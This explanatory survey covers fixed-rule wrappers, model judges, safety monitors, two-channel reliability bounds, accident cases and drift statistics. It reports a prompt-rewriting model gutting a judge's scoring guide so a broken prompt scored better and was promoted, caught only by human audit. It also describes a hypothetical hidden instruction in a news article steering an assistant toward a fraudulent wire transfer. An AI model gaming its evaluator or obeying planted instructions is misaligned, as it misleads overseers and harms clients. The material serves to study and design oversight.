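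Fixed rules can help or hinder an agent's ordinary work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) places short Python conditions between an agent and a database, and reports that they can raise the share of tasks completed, because they block forbidden changes that would otherwise go through silently and leave the database in a state from which the agent could not finish the task. *POLAR* (2026) refuses any change unless its search finds a sufficiently reliable way to undo it. With one small model, the average reward rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks but fell from 0.21 to 0.11 on retail tasks. The rule also blocks legitimate irreversible changes, which may explain the retail result.

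### Checks that outrank a model judge

Developers also use language models to judge the work of other models, and fixed rules can limit the damage when the judge is wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and the software keeps the version with the best score. In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced a code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the software silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier scores, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the software promoted the broken prompt. Shore's example of the mistyped setting involved the same mistake, a silent default.

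Wahi's later design, PROCTOR, applies a change p to the prompt S only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

where M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check and T(p) is 1 if a model judge approves it. The software then keeps the change only if R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S), which means that the changed prompt passes at least as many training cases as the old one. A mechanical rejection therefore overrides the judge's approval, but the judge can't overturn a mechanical rejection. The mechanical checks limit the number of edits and new examples, search for added instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the output format is unchanged.

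In about fifty rounds, PROCTOR logged thirteen rejections and reversals. Six of these undid changes that had passed both the mechanical checks and the judge, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi counts all thirteen as bad changes averted. That seems generous, because two of the changes only exceeded a limit of one new example, when the rewriting model's instructions allowed three. Another was the placeholder incident, which, according to the same paper, only a human audit caught.

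Three of the eleven failure types in Wahi's catalogue have no deterministic remedy. One is a judge's failure to distinguish important issues from trivial ones. An agent reviewing a contract correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon. Another is rigidity about wording. An agent agreed with the human reviewer that a clause was invalid but gave a different, equally good reason, and the judge failed it because a standard phrase was missing. A program could detect the missing phrase but could not determine whether the two reasons were equally good.

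Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem either. Over four rounds, one judge's exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. It rose to 51.9% when the output format required the judge to give its reasons before its score. Another model produced most of the reference scores, so the gain may not extend to agreement with people. PROCTOR's final check has a similar weakness, because a language model decides whether answers pass on some contract tasks. The pass rate used to overrule one judge therefore depends on another model's judgments.

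### Turning text into facts

Four of the five rules in the refund example used the shop's records or a number that the program could compare directly. The fifth relied on the word "damaged", which came from the model's reading of a message. If the customer had complained that the lamp was dimmer than she'd hoped and the model had still entered "damaged", the rule would still have passed. A rule that depends on text is deterministic only after something has turned the text into facts, and a learned model often does that step.

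The gate in *NOMOS* removes part of this problem by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. But the user's messages are still text, which a fixed rule can misread. For example, *POLAR* has an optional mode that uses a fixed text pattern to search recent messages for a word of consent. The search is deterministic, but a refusal such as "yes, I saw that, please don't" might satisfy it.

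Henry, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomWise*, go further than a wrapper and give fixed rules the whole diagnostic decision. Their system works in stages:

1. A language model extracts symptoms from a free-text description.
2. A learned embedding, which places phrases with similar meanings close together, matches each one to a symptom in a list curated by experts.
3. The system records the symptoms as a row of ones and zeros, one for each symptom on the list.
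4. A deterministic module ranks the listed diseases by how well they explain this row.

A language model can then explain the ranking but can't add a diagnosis. A given row always produces the same ranking, but two descriptions of the same illness may lead to different rows.

The evaluation used 42 difficult cases in child neurology, written by experts. The system ranked the diagnosis agreed on by four neurologists first in 30 cases (71%), among the top three in 34 (81%) and among the top five in 37 (88%). These figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how many errors came from reading the text. The evaluation also didn't compare the system with a language model working alone. The ranking formula is secret, which limits the independent checking that is supposed to be an advantage of rules. In at least one case, the system classified a normal bodily pattern as a disease. Its list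 concentrates on diseases, so it had much the same difficulty as a classifier with no "none of these" option.

A row of ones and zeros also has no value for a symptom that nobody mentioned. The rules in *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) never fill such gaps with a silent default. They cover prescribing antibiotics before laboratory results arrive, and they either recommend a class of drug or abstain and give the reason: missing information, unknown risk, conflicting signals, an excluded case or remaining ambiguity. The proposed tests use only synthetic cases with predefined answers, so they can show that the program follows its rules but not that patients do better.

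*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of the reading step. A language model read cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions, and filled in typed fields. A deterministic engine then applied the legal rule to those fields. The system answered 900 of 949 cases correctly. On three tasks whose rules combine several conditions, it made 3 errors in 99 cases. On six tasks that mostly required classifying a single clause, it made 46 errors in 850 cases, because the engine did little more than repeat the model's yes-or-no answer.

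On questions about hearsay evidence, the engine raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 76.6% to 90.4%. When Claude Opus 4.7 filled in the fields instead, the accuracy was 86.2%. The difference is only four cases in 94, but it shows that a system with a deterministic engine still depends on the model that reads the text. The three tasks with several conditions also make the method look better than it is, since Simpson and colleagues chose them because they suited it. On the six tasks they drew at random, the engine had no statistically significant advantage over the two Claude models.

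### When a language model writes the rules

Kumar and Jha (2026) observe in *The Missing Layer* that experts in a field usually can't write formal rules, so translating their knowledge into rules becomes a bottleneck. One solution is to have a language model write the rules.

The case for doing so starts with a weakness of language models, which Simpson and colleagues call exception chain collapse. In their invented law on spacecraft crews, an applicant needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt (D). An applicant meets the requirement if

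A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D alone. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. When the researchers reran the other seven cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong.

By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed and nobody had announced an update. This weakens the claim that language models can't follow nested exceptions. But it strengthens the argument that a business can't certify a decision-maker that changes without notice, whereas a stored rule stays the same until somebody replaces it.

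In the researchers' design, a language model therefore writes the rules once, and a solver, a program that evaluates logical formulas, runs them. The researchers guarantee only that the solver runs the rules correctly. If the model missed a section of the law or misread an exception, the system gives the same wrong answer every time. The solver agreed with the expected answer in all 225 cases of their main benchmark, but it ran reference rules prepared for the test. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that rules and expected answers can agree trivially when the answers are derived from code. LegalBench is better evidence of how well a model writes the rules, because there a model wrote them from published task descriptions, although people added guidance and revised hints.

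Because errors arise when the model writes the rules, people can look for them before anyone relies on those rules. Legal experts write test cases, and each new version must pass them all. But the tests cover only the situations the experts thought of, and nobody has independently reviewed the generated rules against authoritative interpretations of the law. The researchers, who all work for the company that develops the system, leave open whether a changed model could write faulty rules that pass the tests by coincidence.

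In *Sapien*, a model writes a new policy for every task, which leaves experts much less time to review and test each one. The model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work, so text that the agent reads later can't influence the policy.

### How much harm can a rule describe?

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose that every consequential action pass a rules engine that compares typed values, with their units, against hard limits. A validated method, such as a physical simulation, would then confirm the action. Language models may translate people's intentions into typed records and help review evidence, but they have "no place automating consequential safety decisions". The authors argue that a learned model's own confidence can't serve as the check. The company behind the paper builds such a system for aerodynamics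 and satellite orbits, where limits are numbers with units. Even there, a mistranslated instruction that stays within the limits would pass the rules.

The opposing view is that most of the harm a language model can do comes from the meaning of its words, which lists and limits can't capture. For example, a medical chatbot might tell a diabetic patient to stop taking insulin. The tool is "send message", the recipient is correct, and no field contains a forbidden value. A rule that blocked every message about insulin would also block good advice.

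Wahi gives a subtler example from contract review. A limit on contract length is a sound rule if it comes from a professional standard, but not if a model inferred it from three test cases that happened to fail. The wording can be identical in both cases, so checking the text can't tell them apart. Wahi therefore uses a language model to judge meaning, under rules that can overrule it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar division for hospitals, in which fixed rules form the clinical core, language models handle ambiguous messages, and people review the serious cases that remain. None of these researchers has counted what share of harms a rule could express, so "most" is only a judgement.

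Kumar and Jha think people could write down more of these rules than they do. In their hypothetical example, an assistant at a financial firm summarises a news article containing a hidden instruction to recommend that a client wire money to a certain account. The assistant drafts the email, a busy manager sends it, and the client pays. Kumar and Jha argue that the firm lacked a rule allowing news content to inform a summary but not to lead to a recommendation to act, and they describe this rule as both expressible and enforceable. It is easy to express in English, but a program enforcing it would have to recognise a recommendation. That probably requires another learned component, which might have the same weaknesses as the first. A cruder rule could hold back any draft with an account number that isn't in the client's records. That would have stopped this email, but not one that repeated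 a planted tip to sell a share.

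## How much safety does an independent layer add?

A learned component and a separate safety wrapper usually don't fail independently, because a case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Suppose the component fails dangerously in 1 case in 1,000 and the wrapper also fails in 1 case in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both layers would fail together once in a million cases, but because they usually overlap, the actual rate is usually higher.

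As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 case in 100 is hard, such as a road in thick fog, and that each layer fails on 1 in 10 hard cases and never on an easy one. Each layer then fails in 1 case in 1,000 overall. If the layers fail independently of each other on hard cases, both fail on 1 in 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000 of all cases. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 that comes from multiplying their overall failure rates.

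Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula:

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' overall failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their probabilities of failing on a particular case. The covariance measures how much θ₁ and θ₂ rise and fall together. In the example, the product is 0.000001 and the covariance is 0.000099, so multiplying p₁ by p₂ misses 99% of the risk. Engineers rarely know the covariance for a real system. Experiments with independently developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers can't assume it is zero, but also that a second program can help considerably on average.

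### A bound that needs no covariance

Littlewood and Rushby's solution grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where two systems can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The requirement was only that it fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all.

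For a channel as simple as the backup, an assessor can ask how likely it is to be perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously however long it ran. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
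2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
4. B is either perfect or not, whatever today's demand happens to be. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail today, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

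P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain the last step with two urns. One holds a ball for every possible demand, and the balls are black for demands on which A fails. The other holds a ball for every program B's developers might have produced, and the balls are black for flawed programs. Drawing a black ball from one urn doesn't change the chance of drawing one from the other.

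If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The 1 in 100 is the degree of doubt about whether B is perfect, not how often B misses a dangerous case.

Step 4 treats both probabilities as known, but in practice an assessor has to estimate them, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that the channels share a fault, and assume that such a fault always defeats both:

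P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which matches a recommended limit for such claims in British civil nuclear power. The bound in the example then doubles to about 1 in 50,000. Better channels could at most halve it, because C would stay the same. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

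Both estimates are hard to obtain for an AI system. Random testing can support a figure for A down to about 1 in 10,000, if test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use. Drift breaks this condition, so the figure can go out of date even if neither channel changes. The estimate for B rests on its simplicity, formal proof and failure-free tests, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience turning such evidence into a probability of imperfection.

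Years of operation without a failure don't prove that a program is perfect, because one that fails extremely rarely would have the same record. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", meaning that B's probability of failure is below some small number ε. The bound becomes ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B. For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in the reactor's lifetime. This weaker claim raises the bound without C in the example above from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,200.

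### The cost of needless activations

A second layer can also act when nothing is wrong. At Sizewell B, either channel can shut down the reactor needlessly, so the backup adds its own false shutdowns to those of the main system. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to monitored systems, in which one component does the work and a simple monitor can take it out of service. They bound the risk per unit of time by

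c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B × P₂)

The left half covers missed failures. Each costs c₁, F_A is the rate at which the working component fails dangerously, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. The right half covers needless activations. Each costs c₂, P₂ is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could cause them, and F_B is how often a monitor with such a flaw would activate needlessly. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of failures caused by parts the two layers share, such as sensors.

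P₂ may need to be much lower than P₁, because the monitor can cause a needless activation on its own, while a missed failure also requires the working component to fail. Since that component rarely fails, a P₁ of 1 in 1,000 reduces the risk substantially. Littlewood and Rushby give 1 in a million as an example of the P₂ that might be required, unless a needless activation does little harm. If tests show that even a flawed monitor would rarely activate needlessly, a P₂ of about 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

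### What "perfect" leaves out

A monitor can work exactly as specified and still do harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked one of the aircraft's data connections for failure treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

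Littlewood and Rushby do not count this as a failure of the monitor, because its program did what its designers had specified. The mistake was to use the roll rate as a sign of a broken connection. Such a sign matches the real event better in some cases than in others, so no proof about the program can make the match perfect. Likewise, a faultless program for the emergency department's oxygen rule still misses a patient whose sensor reads too high.

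Littlewood and Rushby also describe an Airbus A340 whose warning logic ignored an independent check. In February 2005, two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled how fuel was pumped between tanks, and the system used whichever it rated healthier. Both had faults, and the one it chose could not send commands to the pumps. A third device monitored the fuel levels independently, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A mistaken definition of a "healthy" computer had disabled both the pumping and the warning, which is the kind of shared fault that C represents.

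They recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the argument that the whole system is safe, instead of checking each component against its own requirements. In the A340, a rule about how fuel should be distributed among the tanks could have triggered an alarm much earlier in the flight, and it would probably have caused few false alarms.

### When a better driver makes a worse vehicle

The share of dangerous errors that a wrapper catches may change when the learned component is retrained. If a wrapper catches 90% of one version's dangerous errors, it may catch fewer of the next version's. Engineers therefore can't safely measure this figure once and multiply each new version's error rate by the remaining 10% instead of testing the whole system again.

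The shortcut fails because coverage depends on which errors the component makes. Suppose a car's learned controller creates 10 hazards in some period and the wrapper handles 90% of them, which leaves 1 accident. After more training, the controller creates 4 hazards and the wrapper handles 70% of them, which leaves 1.2 accidents. The vehicle is now slightly less safe even though its controller is much safer. Removing hazards could lower coverage but could not increase accidents, so the retrained controller must also have created some new hazards that the wrapper can't handle.

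Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their controller was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved versions of it, called checkpoints, at five points in its training. The safety monitor was software with no learned parts, and it used a LiDAR sensor, which the controller did not use. It tracked objects between two consecutive scans, estimated their relative speed, and braked if the car came too close to an object to stop in time.

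Each checkpoint drove the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. The researchers first let the controller drive alone and recorded all its actions, then replayed each trip with the monitor running. In trips that had ended in a crash, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. An earlier false alarm would have slowed the car, so the same hazard might never have arisen and the two runs would not have been comparable.

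In the table, each cell gives the controller's crashes per 100 km without the monitor, then with it, and the monitor's coverage in brackets.

| Traffic | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95 → 22.8 (76%) | 50 → 12.0 (76%) | 66 → 20.5 (69%) | 54 → 15.1 (72%) | 29 → 12.5 (57%) |
| Twice the pedestrians | 95 → 25.7 (73%) | 48 → 13.0 (73%) | 68 → 20.4 (70%) | 64 → 21.8 (66%) | 32 → 14.7 (54%) |
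| Twice the vehicles | 96 → 27.8 (71%) | 69 → 17.3 (75%) | 76 → 22.0 (71%) | 79 → 21.3 (73%) | 51 → 20.4 (60%) |
| Twice both | 97 → 26.2 (73%) | 74 → 19.2 (74%) | 79 → 23.7 (70%) | 80 → 24.0 (70%) | 55 → 22.0 (60%) |

The monitor prevented more than half of the crashes at every checkpoint. But checkpoint 5, the safest checkpoint without the monitor, crashed more often than checkpoint 2 in all four traffic conditions when both had it. The difference was largest with twice the vehicles, where checkpoint 5 caused 26% fewer crashes than checkpoint 2 when neither had the monitor and 18% more when both did. In default traffic, the difference with the monitor was about 4%, which could be due to chance.

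Anyone who assumed that the coverage measured at checkpoint 2 still applied at checkpoint 5 would have predicted 10.7 crashes per 100 km, averaged over the traffic conditions. The actual figure was 17.4. The monitor's separate sensor and code did not prevent this error, because the monitor was unchanged and only the hazards it faced were different.

The simulated car was extremely unsafe. Without the monitor, even the best checkpoint crashed about every 3.4 km. Terrosi and colleagues trained only one controller, so they cannot estimate how common the effect is, and they present their result as proof that it can happen. Their method also favours the monitor, which could prevent crashes but never cause one. Even in its best conditions, the monitor raised a false alert in about 0.4% of time steps. At ten steps per second, that averages more than two a minute, although they may have come in bursts.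 On a real road, each might have made the car brake suddenly in front of another.

These results are compatible with Littlewood and Rushby's bound. The LiDAR monitor missed at least 24% of the crashes at every checkpoint, so p_B, the probability that it was imperfect, was 1. The bound then implies only that the vehicle will crash no more often than its controller would alone, which was true throughout. A perfect monitor would have 100% coverage whatever hazards the controller created, even after retraining. Engineers who can plausibly claim that their monitor is perfect therefore need to re-estimate only the controller's failure rate after retraining, along with any risk from shared parts. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers who can't make this claim must reassess the whole system after every change to the learned component.

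### Measuring what a monitor adds and costs

Coverage also leaves out how much useful work a monitor prevents. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. They give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which records how well the system does its job. They then compare the learned component alone, the component with its monitor, and an ideal component that makes no errors:

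- Safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(alone)
- Residual hazard = average of S(ideal) − S(with monitor)
- Availability cost = average of M(alone) − M(with monitor)

The hazard of the unmonitored component is the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard. In the default traffic of Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the safety gain, measured in crashes per 100 km, fell from 38.0 at checkpoint 2 to 16.5 at checkpoint 5. That drop alone would not matter, because a better driver needs less help. But the residual hazard, which is what matters to the passengers, rose from 12.0 to 12.5.

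Guérin and colleagues tested a pedestrian-braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian suddenly stepped out from between parked cars, with various disturbances to the camera image, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. When they scored the monitor on how well it spotted the detector's errors, it seemed to remove about three-quarters of the hazard while reducing availability by only 0.065. It did much worse when they scored complete runs. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced availability by 80%.

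The 80% partly reflects the set-up, because a car never started moving again after it braked and the researchers deliberately degraded the images. The figure would probably be lower in clear weather. But the same monitor looked good when the researchers counted detection errors and nearly useless when they counted accidents, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that a monitor makes a system safer.

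A needless rejection can even reduce safety. In another of their tests, a monitor checked a drone's choice of emergency landing site and rejected sites that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected every candidate, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor appeared to remove 80% of the hazard when the researchers checked only whether it caught unsafe sites, but about a third when they compared where the drone would actually have landed. The second figure was lower because the monitor sometimes rejected good sites when there was no safe alternative.

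### The emergency brake that was switched off in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo XC90, had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. That system switched off automatically whenever Uber's driving system was in control, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

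According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each new classification it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms. The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her.

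Uber relied on a human operator to intervene in emergencies. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as its probable cause.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set those priorities. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

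Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it would have reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The manufacturer ran this simulation itself, for a single accident, and assumed ideal sensors, so the result does not show how often the braking would prevent collisions on real roads. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

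### What standards ask for

Aviation authorities have long doubted that careful development alone can justify trust in one complex program. Littlewood and Rushby cite a position paper by certification experts from Europe and the Americas that recommended additional protection, such as diverse versions of a function or a simple design. They also describe aircraft guidelines of the time that allowed a system requiring Level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a Level A monitor with a working channel developed only to the less demanding Level C.

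*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM International in 2021 and still the active edition in March 2026, takes a similar approach. Under this standard, engineers can bound an untrusted function while it runs instead of proving it safe at the design stage. The components that do the bounding must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets, and the standard also includes requirements and best practices for determining their coverage.

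Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the subject in a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). One arrangement it covers is a safety function without AI that protects equipment controlled by AI, which is the role of a safety wrapper. The report was still current in August 2026, but the certification company Nemko points out that it offers guidance and does not impose mandatory requirements. A technical specification, TS 22440, is due to build on it. According to ISO/IEC's timetable, the comment period on the committee draft of the specification's third part, which contains examples of application, closed in April 2026.

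## Which statistics show that the data have drifted?

To check whether a failure rate measured in testing still applies, a drift monitor compares a batch of recent cases with the reference data. Ideally it would compare the model's decisions with what later happened to each patient or borrower. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore use drift in the inputs and predictions as a stand-in.

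Some drift statistics measure only the size of a difference. Others come from statistical tests, which also account for the number of cases and produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The two kinds of statistic can therefore disagree about whether the same data have drifted.

### Counting cases in bands

The population stability index (PSI), a favourite in credit scoring, divides a feature into bands. It compares each band's share of the reference data, pᵢ, with its share of the live data, qᵢ:

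PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Suppose that the patients of the invented emergency department have become older:

| Age band | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to the PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 30% | −0.10 × ln 0.75 = 0.029 |
| 40 to 69 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 70 and over | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln 1.4 = 0.034 |

The PSI is about 0.06. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the oldest band has grown by 40%.

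The PSI also misses any change inside a band. If every patient over 70 were ten years older, the PSI would not change. A tiny band can also dominate the total. One that grows from 0.1% to 2% of patients adds 0.057, almost as much as the whole change in the table. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single such band can cause a false alarm. It compares the PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that never exceeds ln 2 but is less sensitive to real shifts. If a band is empty in one sample but not in the other, the PSI is infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes.

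The chi-squared test works on the same bands but uses counts instead of shares:

X² = Σᵢ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Oᵢ is the number of live cases in a band, and Eᵢ is the number expected if the shares had not changed. This version treats the reference shares as exact, which is reasonable for three years of visits. With a small reference sample, the sum runs over both samples. Among 200 recent patients, the department would expect 80, 70 and 50 in the three bands and finds 60, 70 and 70. X² is then 5 + 0 + 8 = 13, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.15% of the time. Among 40 patients with the same percentages, X² is 2.6, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 27% of the time. The PSI is 0.06 in both cases.

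This sensitivity to sample size becomes a nuisance in large systems. With 100,000 patients, X² reaches 16 if just 0.5% of them move from the youngest age band to the oldest.

### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bands. For each value z of a feature, let F(z) be the share of cases at or below z. The statistic is the largest gap between the reference curve and the live one:

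D = max over z of |F_live(z) − F_ref(z)|

In the example, 40% of patients in the reference data but only 30% in the live data are under 40, so D is at least 0.10. A change anywhere in the distribution can affect D, including a shift between ages that would have fallen in the same band.

The KS test is weak at the extremes, where a medical monitor may need it most. Suppose the share of patients with an oxygen saturation below 90% doubles from 2% to 4%, while the rest of the distribution keeps its shape. D is then only 0.02, and the test would need about 4,600 patients to reach the usual 5% significance level. A chi-squared test with two categories, below 90% and everyone else, would need roughly 200, but someone would have to know in advance to use 90% as the cutoff.

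Both tests examine one feature at a time, so they also miss changes in the relationships between features. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have low blood pressure. At first the same patients have both, but later no patient has both. The share with each symptom is still 50%, so no test on fever alone or blood pressure alone can detect the change, although the patients are clinically very different.

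### Comparing whole records

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares complete records. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a similarity of 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

MMD² = average k(two reference records) + average k(two live records) − 2 × average k(one of each)

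If the samples come from the same distribution, a reference record resembles a live record as much as it resembles another reference record, and MMD² is close to zero. In the fever and blood pressure example, each patient can be written as a pair of zeros and ones, with σ set to 1. Two random patients from the same period have an average similarity of (1 + e⁻²)/2, or 0.57. Two from different periods always differ in exactly one symptom, so their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. MMD² is therefore about 0.40, which clearly shows the change that the single-feature tests missed.

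To get a p-value, the monitor mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the original. This permutation test is slow for big samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. The result also depends on the kernel and on the units of each feature, since a feature with values in the thousands can outweigh one measured in years.

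Another way to compare whole records is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The monitor labels reference records 0 and live records 1, trains the classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the data have changed. A binomial test gives the probability of reaching that accuracy if the true rate were 50%. The method can find complicated differences, and the records the classifier most confidently labels as new show an engineer what has changed. But the method uses half the data for training and can miss a difference that the classifier fails to learn. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) adds that the method gives only a yes or no, not the size of the shift.

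A monitor can also ignore the inputs and test the model's outputs, for instance with a KS test on the emergency department's urgency scores. This reduces a complicated record to a few numbers that matter for the decision. Rabanser and colleagues build on an earlier proof that covers cases where only the mix of outcomes has changed. In those cases, a shift in the inputs always shows in a classifier's outputs if its confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for cases of each true class) is invertible. Otherwise, changes can cancel out. If the department received more frail old patients and more badly injured young ones, but fewer other patients with high scores, the distribution of scores might stay the same.

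### Trying the methods on altered images

Rabanser and colleagues published the standard comparison of these methods in 2018 and 2019. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the photographs of animals and vehicles. Their pipeline has two stages:

1. Reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. The options included principal components, random projections, the internal codes of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images), and the outputs of a classifier already trained on the task. These outputs could be "soft", meaning a confidence for each of the ten classes, or "hard", meaning just the predicted class. One option skipped the reduction and used raw pixels.
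2. Compare the reduced reference and live samples with a test, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 5%. For lists of numbers this was either MMD or a separate KS test on each number. With K separate tests, the alarm required a p-value below 5%/K, a precaution called the Bonferroni correction. Hard outputs got a chi-squared test, and a classifier trained to tell old from new got a binomial test.

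The researchers then altered the live images. They added noise at three strengths; rotated, moved and enlarged images; made tiny adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier; and removed images of one class. Some shifts combined a change to the images with a change to the mix of classes. They varied the share of affected images (10%, 50% or 100%) and the number of live images tested (from 10 to 10,000), and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected.

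| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on soft outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on codes from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Chi-squared test on hard outputs | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

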